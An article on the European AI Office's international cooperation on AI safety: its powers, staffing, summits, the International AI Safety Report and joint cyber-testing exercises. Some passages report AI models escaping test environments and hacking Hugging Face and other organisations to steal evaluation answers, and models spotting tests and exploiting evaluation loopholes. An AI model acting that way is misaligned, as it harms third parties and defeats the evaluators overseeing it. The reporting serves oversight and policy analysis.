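# The European AI Office's international AI safety cooperation

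## What the AI Office is and why it acts abroad

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the European Union's rules for the most capable AI models. It started work in Brussels in 2024, inside the Commission's digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The Office also represents the EU among the government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Most of these bodies are AI safety institutes, which governments began to announce in November 2023. The Office is unusual among them because the institutes normally have no power to regulate.

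The AI Office works abroad for fairly practical reasons. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers models on the EU market wherever their makers are based, and as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* pointed out, most of the companies that will face enforcement are not European. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned in November 2026 that incidents with AI agents are often international and likely to recur, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). And what is, by its own account, the largest government team working on the risks of advanced AI is in London, outside the EU.

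Two terms in the AI Act define what the Office supervises. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, an exclusion that has since caused trouble. Systemic risk is risk that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the Commission's list of such risks, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation.

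### Founding and structure

The European Commission established the AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024. By then, the EU's legislators had agreed politically on the AI Act, which the Office enforces, but had not yet adopted it. The Commission wanted preparations to begin at once. It staffed the Office largely by reassigning officials within DG CONNECT and funded its operations from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund.

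The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. A footnote in the decision specifies that it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules either. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission, so any mention of the AI Office in the law refers to the Commission, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*. If the Office demands a document from OpenAI, for example, the demand legally comes from the Commission.

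The Commission announced the office's internal structure on 29 May 2024, with work to begin on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The European Commission's *European AI Office* page now lists six units. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit do most of the work relevant to advanced models. The other four fund research or promote the use of AI, including in medicine. A Lead Scientific Advisor and an adviser for international affairs work alongside the units.

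The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in May 2025 despite dozens of applications, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it remained empty that autumn and that the safety unit also had no head. For more than a year after it opened, the Office therefore lacked the two people whom foreign institutes would most naturally have treated as their scientific counterparts. No unit is dedicated to international work. Besides the adviser, the AI for Societal Good unit handles projects abroad in fields such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to EUbusiness, but this work is very different from testing models for dangerous capabilities.

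### The international mandate, and who speaks for the EU

The founding decision gives the Office a short legal basis for acting abroad. Under Article 2, the Office is to contribute to a "strategic, coherent and effective Union approach to international initiatives on AI", in coordination with the member states. Article 7 adds that it is to promote the EU's approach to trustworthy AI, contribute to cooperation on regulation and governance, and help put international agreements into practice. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the text, the new structure should "have a global vocation".

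The AI Act adds little to the Office's international role. Article 64 has the Commission "develop Union expertise and capabilities in the field of AI" through the Office, which is mostly a task within the EU. But the Act's definition of the Office covers "AI governance" as provided for in the January 2024 decision, so that decision remains the main source of the international role.

Both articles of the decision use the verb "contribute", and neither lets the Office commit the EU to anything. Under the EU treaties, the Commission as a whole represents the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy. In that field, the decision expressly preserves the role of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. This division could become awkward because a model that can mount cyberattacks is a security matter as well as a product on the market.

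Who speaks for the EU depends on what is at stake. The Office attends the expert forums. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) entry lists the OECD itself, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe, international standards bodies and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and calls the Office the EU's "primary institutional voice on AI policy". That description overstates the Office's role if it suggests that the Office makes the policy. Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, makes the political promises. In autumn 2026 she pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen makes the largest announcements. In her State of the Union address that September, she said the EU would convene AI companies to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development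 at the frontier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

### Powers over general-purpose models

Developers' obligations under the AI Act took effect in August 2025, but the Office could only ask developers to cooperate until it gained the power to enforce those obligations. That power took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) confirmed.

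*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Office's powers article by article. Under Article 91, the Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. If this is not enough, or if the independent experts on its Scientific Panel raise a formal alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model directly or appoint panel experts to do so. The provider must then give access through a programming interface or other technical means, and the Office can also request the source code. Under Article 93, the Office can require a company to comply or to reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before going that far, it may open a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers there binding, much as it does in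 competition cases.

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and does not have to wait for 27 national regulators. Christoph put the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion.

The first real case came quickly and did not fit the law well. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web about the OpenAI breach: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have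 changed in response. But the Act generally exempts developers' testing before release, as the New York Times noted in a report summarised by Uuk, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. In November three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

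### A regulator among safety institutes

In 2024, when these powers were still two years away, it was natural to group the Office with the AI safety institutes (AISIs). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) noted that people often considered it "AISI-like". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) explained why. It took as its model the British, American and Japanese institutes, which were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central activity is evaluation, which means giving an AI system a series of tasks to find out what it can do, particularly in dangerous areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Office had a safety unit, treated evaluations as core work and had begun technical partnerships with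 institutes. The paper also predicted that the Office would represent the EU at the first meeting of the institutes' international network in November 2024.

The Office does similar work to the AI safety institutes but has greater legal powers. Araujo and colleagues at the time described its mandate as much broader and stronger. The American and Japanese institutes develop methods and guidelines that companies may adopt or ignore, while the Office's methods feed into decisions that can cost a company billions.

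An institute without legal powers can test a model only if the developer allows it, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Some analysts have worried that this closeness could affect its impartiality. The Office also depended on developers' permission until August 2026, when it gained the power to compel access. The Next Web reported that in the months before, the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually capable at cyberattacks. Voluntary access can still have an advantage, because a developer may let an institute it trusts test a model before release, a stage the AI Act largely does not regulate.

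AI safety institutes vary widely in size. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people at the American institute in 2024, with $10 million in funding. The British institute said in August 2025 that it employed about 250 people, some 90 of them in technical roles, when the whole AI Office had just over 125. The British institute also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the Office. Transformer attributed much of the staffing gap to hiring rules. Commission staff must be EU citizens, there is informal pressure to balance nationalities, recruitment takes months, and recent posts paid the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000. The British institute can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and pay above normal civil-service rates. At least two AI Office staff moved there in 2025.

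The institutes, like the Office, are government bodies. The British one has more freedom to act because its founders deliberately exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy. The Office has less, since it works under DG CONNECT's annual management plan and the Commission, a political body, takes the formal decisions. Its founding text also asks it to support the EU's competitiveness and economic growth, so it both promotes and polices the industry. The institutes that Araujo and colleagues studied had a narrower remit. The Scientific Panel partly compensates for the Office's limited independence, because the panel's experts are independent and their alerts can trigger an evaluation.

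### How many people, and are there enough?

Published figures for the Office's size vary, mainly because they come from different months and count different things. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, also gave an early count in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), and *The European AI Office*, on the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, gives another. The most authoritative figure comes from Virkkunen's written reply to the Parliament in June 2026, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

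| Date | Whole Office | Staff on safety or enforcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 140 (planned) | | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | about 85 | about 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | | Transformer |
| June 2026 | more than 140 | over 40 in the AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | | 36 in the unit evaluating advanced models | The Next Web |
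| 31 July 2026 | | 38 "additional" people to monitor companies | McNeil |
| September 2026 | | about 40 in the AI Safety unit | Uuk, from the New York Times |

The AI Office had an estimated 140 or so staff in mid-2026, about 40 of them working on safety, which is the best estimate available. The team of 36 is probably the same safety unit, counted on another day or without some of its support staff, though The Next Web gave no breakdown. McNeil's figure of 38 is harder to reconcile with these totals. If all 38 were added to the existing staff, the Office would now have nearly 180 people, but the New York Times found only about 40 in the safety unit two months later. The recruits may have gone elsewhere or not yet started, or the figure may describe the team that was already there.

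Whichever count is right, critics have said for years that the Office has too few staff. Voss wrote in December 2024 that it was "massively understaffed" and needed more than 200 people to implement the rules. In May 2026, Voss and four other members of the Parliament wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cited, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In September 2026, the New York Times concluded that limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. At about the same time, Voss made a somewhat different complaint, which more staff would not necessarily resolve: the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI, and enforcement was "not on the level" it should be.

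The Commission addressed resources in its June reply, which predates these last two criticisms. Virkkunen gave the staff numbers and stressed that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office could also draw on DG CONNECT's cybersecurity unit and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She also noted that from August companies would have to hand over information and, where necessary, give access to their models. This last point is the strongest, because a regulator that can compel answers needs fewer people to find information, though it still needs people who can tell whether the answers are true. The Office can appoint outside experts for that, but Christoph judged that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models were even scarcer than the Office's own staff.

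## The AI summits and the International AI Safety Report

The first AI summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The EU and the other participants agreed that the most advanced models carry particular safety risks and asked for a shared scientific report on them. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Only the first had "safety" in its title, and later hosts widened the agenda. The International AI Safety Report, however, became narrower and now deals mostly with the risks that the AI Office's safety unit works on.

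### Seoul and the Statement of Intent

On 21 May 2024 the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, along with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, Germany and Italy signed individually, while the other 24 EU member states took part only through the EU.

The Statement is short and consists almost entirely of intentions. The leaders promise no money, deadlines or tests (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). They intend to draw on shared scientific work, including the International AI Safety Report, when they set and align their policies, but only "where appropriate". They also intend to promote international standards and to make their technical methods complementary and interoperable, so that one country's testers could interpret another's results.

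The Statement lists the practical work in a single sentence, after the words "may include", so a signatory could do none of it and still honour the Statement. The list covers sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks; monitoring harms and incidents; exchanging or jointly building evaluations; and setting up shared technical resources.

That looseness probably helped the EU. The Statement commends "public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes", which is broad enough to include a regulator. With a stricter text, the signatories might have had to settle what a body with enforcement powers may tell foreign testers about the companies it supervises. Nobody needed an answer in May 2024, because the AI Office's enforcement powers were still two years away. The Commission presented the Office's structure only eight days after the signing.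 The leaders also declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", which became the Network. The Office joined it that November.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the next meeting, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025. Von der Leyen announced InvestAI there, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. The AI Office had a much less visible part in the summit, where the Network it belongs to presented the results of a joint testing exercise.

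About 60 countries and the EU signed the closing statement. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* summarizes it as a call for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. The signatories praised the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but made no new commitment to test advanced models.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance objected to regulation in general, which he claimed could "kill a transformative industry", and told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Axios (2025). He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, a dig at China, which did sign. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* described the British government as "tight-lipped" on the day. A government spokesperson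 then said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

Many people who work on AI risk thought the Paris summit had sidelined the subject. The computer scientist Stuart Russell felt the summit had turned from risk to "commercial opportunities", according to an article in The Straits Times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". According to the Straits Times article, the French set the overall tone, but American pressure was the main reason talk of risk and governance ended up in back rooms and side discussions.

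The French organisers had planned a broader meeting from the start. Their programme had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. They argued that a summit meant to include most of the world had to discuss what most countries wanted from AI, and that safety was still being addressed, since the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in time for the meeting. This is a fair defence of the agenda. It does less to explain why governments promised less on testing in the closing statement than eleven signatories had in Seoul, in a text that was itself mostly statements of intent.

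*World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also reported a change in the EU, which it described as having "backed away from its strictest proposals". This was partly right, as the Commission announced in the same week that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. But the rules that the AI Office enforces remained in place, and developers' obligations under the AI Act took effect that August as planned.

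India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described the summit as the first opportunity for the Global South to lead on AI governance. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, saw AI safety in poorer countries as closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions were ready for it, and saw fair access to computing power and data as essential. The British government planned to showcase the second edition of the International AI Safety Report at the summit.

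### How the Report is made

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage them. After the Bletchley summit, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. UK AISI provides the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep it "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". A year later the secretariat was still in London, though now shared with Bengio's institute in Montreal, and the Report was still under British Crown copyright.

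The editions follow the summit calendar closely. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, less than two weeks before New Delhi. Because the field changes quickly, two shorter updates came out between the full editions. The second update, summarised in the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), covered the safety frameworks that 12 companies had published that year. Outsiders found it difficult to verify whether the companies followed them.

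The report is written in stages, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described for the second edition. A team of more than 30 writers drafted the chapters, and outside specialists reviewed the early versions. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, industry, civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers used the comments they found appropriate. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies that the AI Office supervises could comment on the text but had no power to change it.

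The second edition is narrower than the first. It covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel would deal with broader concerns. Its scope is close to the AI Act's idea of systemic risk.

The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The AI Office's new power to evaluate models is less useful if they behave differently when tested.

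### The EU's seat on the panel

In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed Juha Heikkilä, Adviser for Artificial Intelligence at the European AI Office, as the EU's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel. France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain also had nominees. Some panel members were academics or worked in industry, but Heikkilä came from a body that would soon enforce rules on the models under review.

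His formal influence was small. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the principles and procedures for the first edition, which gave the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and content, including wording. The panel was to meet at least twice and comment on drafts. If its members disagreed, the Chair and the secretariat would seek consensus, and if that failed, the Chair would decide. A nominee who still objected could ask for the differing view to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

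The EU cannot block a finding, and it cannot use the Report to endorse the AI Act, because the Report may not make policy recommendations. The second edition describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". The EU's nominee can still correct errors and point the writers to evidence, and a published dissent from the EU would reflect badly on a document meant to show common ground. Panel members are also tasked with promoting the findings at home.

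These limits are arguably good for the Office. If governments could negotiate the text line by line, a company facing enforcement could dismiss the Report as political. Because they can't, the Office can cite it as the work of independent scientists, including some whom the Office's critics in industry take seriously.

### The Report and the EU's Code of Practice

The Report has a closer connection to EU regulation through the people who wrote it. In July 2025 the Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in working groups. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) were responsible for its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models.

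Four of the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on that chapter also appear in the second edition of the Report. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups as well as the Report. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another and was a senior adviser to the Report. Daniel Privitera was a vice-chair for the Code and, during its last months, from February to July 2025, was also special adviser to Bengio on the Report. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, reviewed the Report informally.

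The Code and the Report also overlap in subject. The four systemic risks that the Code singles out, from weapons to harmful manipulation, are all on the Commission's list and in the Report's second edition, although the Report's chapter on weapons covers only biological and chemical ones. This overlap is good evidence that the two documents come from the same circle of researchers and the same literature. It is weaker evidence that the Code's drafters worked from the Report, since people who had spent two years on these risks would probably have chosen a similar list anyway.

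The overlap has continued. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who informally reviewed the second edition, now chairs the AI Office's Scientific Panel. Few people are qualified to do such work and the Office is so short of experts that some duplication was hard to avoid, though a critic could call this a closed circle.

### An edition without the United States

In July 2025 the panel still had an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. By February 2026 the United States was no longer listed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists nominees from 29 nations, including China, and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason.

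The loss of US backing was mostly symbolic. Researchers at Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the second edition, and the large American developers reviewed it. But governments created the Report so that they could argue from the same facts, and the United States, which has the most influence over frontier developers, no longer endorses those facts. If the United States later disputes a risk that the Office acts on, the European Commission cannot disclaim the Report in the same way, because its own official sat on the panel.

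### The campaign for a global agreement

In 2026, diplomacy extended well beyond the summit series. Within about six weeks that summer, the G7 invited the heads of frontier AI companies to join its leaders at Évian in France, and the UN brought all 193 member states to Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Later that summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing. In her State of the Union address on 16 September, von der Leyen called for international collaboration on testing and evaluating frontier models, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

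Five days later she signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* for the Commission. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 the next day. Norway and Finland headed the list, which also included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

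The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to judge the risks. They wanted governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

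This is much more specific than anything from Seoul or Paris. It also put the Commission in a slightly odd position, because von der Leyen was now asking the world to make testing before release mandatory, while the AI Act largely leaves that period unregulated. However, the call creates no obligations, and Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed it. Without the United States and China, mandatory testing would miss most of the companies that build frontier models.

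On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and announced what the French government calls the Paris Call and the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed at first. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

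Neither the EU nor the Commission was on either list, but their absence does not imply opposition. The signatories cited the September call, which von der Leyen had signed, among the efforts they were building on, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) page noted that the declaration remained open to new endorsements. Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", a phrase that fits the EU badly because its authority for general-purpose models is the Commission.

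The declaration would affect the AI Office even if the EU never joined. Its signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models and recognise that the Network, of which the Office is a member, can help make results comparable between countries. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, where the summer's incidents had happened. They promised less on outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with existing arrangements. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak, and also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits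 on risk. CeSIA's criticism is hard to dispute, since a developer could sign without changing its testing arrangements.

Virkkunen is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk's summary of a November Financial Times report, the EU renewed this effort after the American midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The EU hopes that President Trump's weaker position and voters' anger at large technology companies will make a deal more likely. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with Congress but acknowledged that it would take time.

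Congress could pass laws that bring American rules closer to European ones, but it cannot negotiate an agreement in the president's place. The United States belongs to all three forums and is due to chair the G7 in 2027. The G20 looks somewhat more promising because the United Kingdom takes over its presidency next, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global AI agreement.

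What the EU would ask for is still fairly open. The September call left the design of an international institution to the UN's members. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to support a proposal from Canada for a Technology Stability Board for AI. They also wanted the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers report about their computing power and evaluation results, which it could begin without waiting for the United States.

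## The AI Office in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after leaders in Seoul declared their wish to create it. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the first chair. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a think-tank paper from just before the launch, pointed out that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul Statement of Intent and were potential members, but that the US government named Kenya as the tenth member instead in September 2024.

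The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", a phrase broad enough to include the AI Office. Its four aims are to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, build common practices for testing it, find shared ways of interpreting the test results, and include countries at all levels of development by sharing information and tools. Each aim is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the statement commits members to very little.

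The meeting had three working tracks, on AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. For the first track, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency that housed US AISI, announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content. The money came from the United States, Australia, South Korea and private funders, and the fact sheet did not list the EU as a funder. The AI Office focused on the risk assessment track.

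The United States had its own reason to want the AI Office in the Network. The Office had until May 2025 to produce a code of practice for frontier AI developers, almost all of them American. CSIS argued that the Office might draw on the Network's work to meet that deadline, and that shared membership gave the United States a chance to shape norms that the EU might then apply.

### Two European members

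The European Commission and France belong to the Network separately. France's membership originated in an AI evaluation programme that two national research bodies, LNE and Inria, announced in May 2024. The French member is now the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). INESIA adds expertise to the European side but no legal authority over general-purpose models. The other 26 member states take part only through the Commission.

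France and the AI Office have so far done mostly different work. In the Network's largest joint test, France contributed tasks, translated material and checked how models behaved in French, while the AI Office ran cyberattack tests.

A third European body may soon want to join the Network. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute to analyse advanced models and work with international partners on common standards, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). Its mandate is still unsettled. A German seat would bring more European testers into the Network, which could help the understaffed AI Office, but it would also make it harder to maintain the "coherent" Union approach called for in the Office's founding decision.

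### The Joint Statement on Risk Assessment

The AI Office's clearest contribution to the launch was a short technical document on assessing the risks of advanced AI. The Office coordinated it with the UK, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members agreed that a good assessment has six qualities.

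A risk assessment should be actionable, meaning that it leads to measures proportionate to the risk. It should be transparent about methods and results, as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrecy allow. It should be comprehensive, using several methods and tracing each finding to the harm it could cause once people use the system, including the effects of large-scale adoption. It should also be multistakeholder, which means that computer scientists work with specialists in the risk concerned, and that the assessors hear from companies, researchers, civil society and the people who might be harmed. Assessments should be iterative, repeated during development, before release and afterwards, and reproducible, so that an outside evaluator can repeat the work and check it.

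The first quality is the most demanding in practice. An institute might want to know whether a model could help criminals break into company networks. If it reports only that the model scored 40 percent on a hacking test, nobody can tell whether that is a lot. To make the assessment actionable, the institute would work with security experts before testing to set a limit, such as no more than one successful takeover of a simulated company network in 20 attempts. It would also decide what happens if the model exceeds that limit. For example, the developer might offer the model only to vetted customers until better safeguards bring the rate down. If the model then succeeded in six of 20 attempts, everyone would already know how to respond. These numbers are only illustrative, because the Network did not set any limits itself.

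The Network did not bind its members to the six qualities. Members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments" in line with their own frameworks, and they have the same flexibility in weighing risks against benefits. The AI Office could hardly have signed anything stricter, since the AI Act determines what it may demand from a company. The clause also means that two members could assess the same model by the same six qualities and reach opposite decisions about it.

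It is unclear how much the Joint Statement influenced European rules. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published eight months later, requires evaluations to be reproducible, but this is weak evidence of influence because any group of scientists would have asked for the same. The Joint Statement goes further than the AI Act on one point by calling for assessment throughout development, a period the Act largely does not regulate.

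### Three joint testing exercises

Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint test, a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, abilities in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, and this sensitivity became the main theme of the later exercises.

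The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested how safely models behaved in conversation across several languages. The European Commission took part.

The third exercise was the largest. It tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The Network published the results in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists participants from nine of the ten members. The United States is not among them, although the testers used a version of one benchmark that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to US AISI, had built.

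Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The two models tested as agents behaved safely in only about 46 and 23 percent of tasks on average, while the best results in the conversational exercise had reached about 99 percent. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The testers also had two other models grade the agents' behaviour, but these graders often disagreed with human annotators and were usually more lenient. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, does not list the AI Office among the contributors to this half.

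In the Network's third joint testing exercise, the Office worked on the half on cyberattacks, which UK AISI led. The Office, the UK and Australia ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

The three teams tested two openly available models, which they called Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. In each puzzle, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by breaking into a system or cracking a code. Intercode has 79 tasks, and Cybench has 40 harder, professional-level ones. The teams first ran both sets with the same settings to check that their equipment gave comparable results. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that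 language models read and write) per attempt. Then they changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | What the teams tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (how random the model's output is) | Five values from 0.55 to 1.15 | One model did worse at high values, the other hardly changed |
| Attempts per task | Up to ten | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
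| Prompt | Two versions with extra instructions on reasoning | No improvement |
| Tools | No Python tool, or no command-line tools | Slightly lower scores, as the agents found ways around the loss |

With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E scored about 0.68 on Intercode and Model F about 0.57, where 1 means success in every attempt. On Cybench, they scored only about 0.11 and 0.08. These scores are for two open models from 2025 and are now out of date. A year later, OpenAI's models were hacking a real company to cheat on a test.

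The lessons on method have lasted better. On about half of the 79 Intercode tasks, the models succeeded in some attempts and failed in others (39 tasks for Model E and 45 for Model F), so a single run can easily mislead. Five runs gave most of the available certainty, and ten added little more. This is useful for the AI Office to know because it is very short of staff and every extra run takes time and computing power.

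More tokens did not help either. Model E used up its allowance in about 81 percent of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit made almost no difference because the model tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Model F more often stopped before completing the task. An evaluator who looked only at how often Model E ran out of tokens would have wrongly concluded that it needed a higher limit.

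Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode prompt gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which alone ruined four of ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks by other routes, but Seah and colleagues concluded that the scores may understate what the models could do. For a regulator, underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them, because a dangerous model can then appear harmless.

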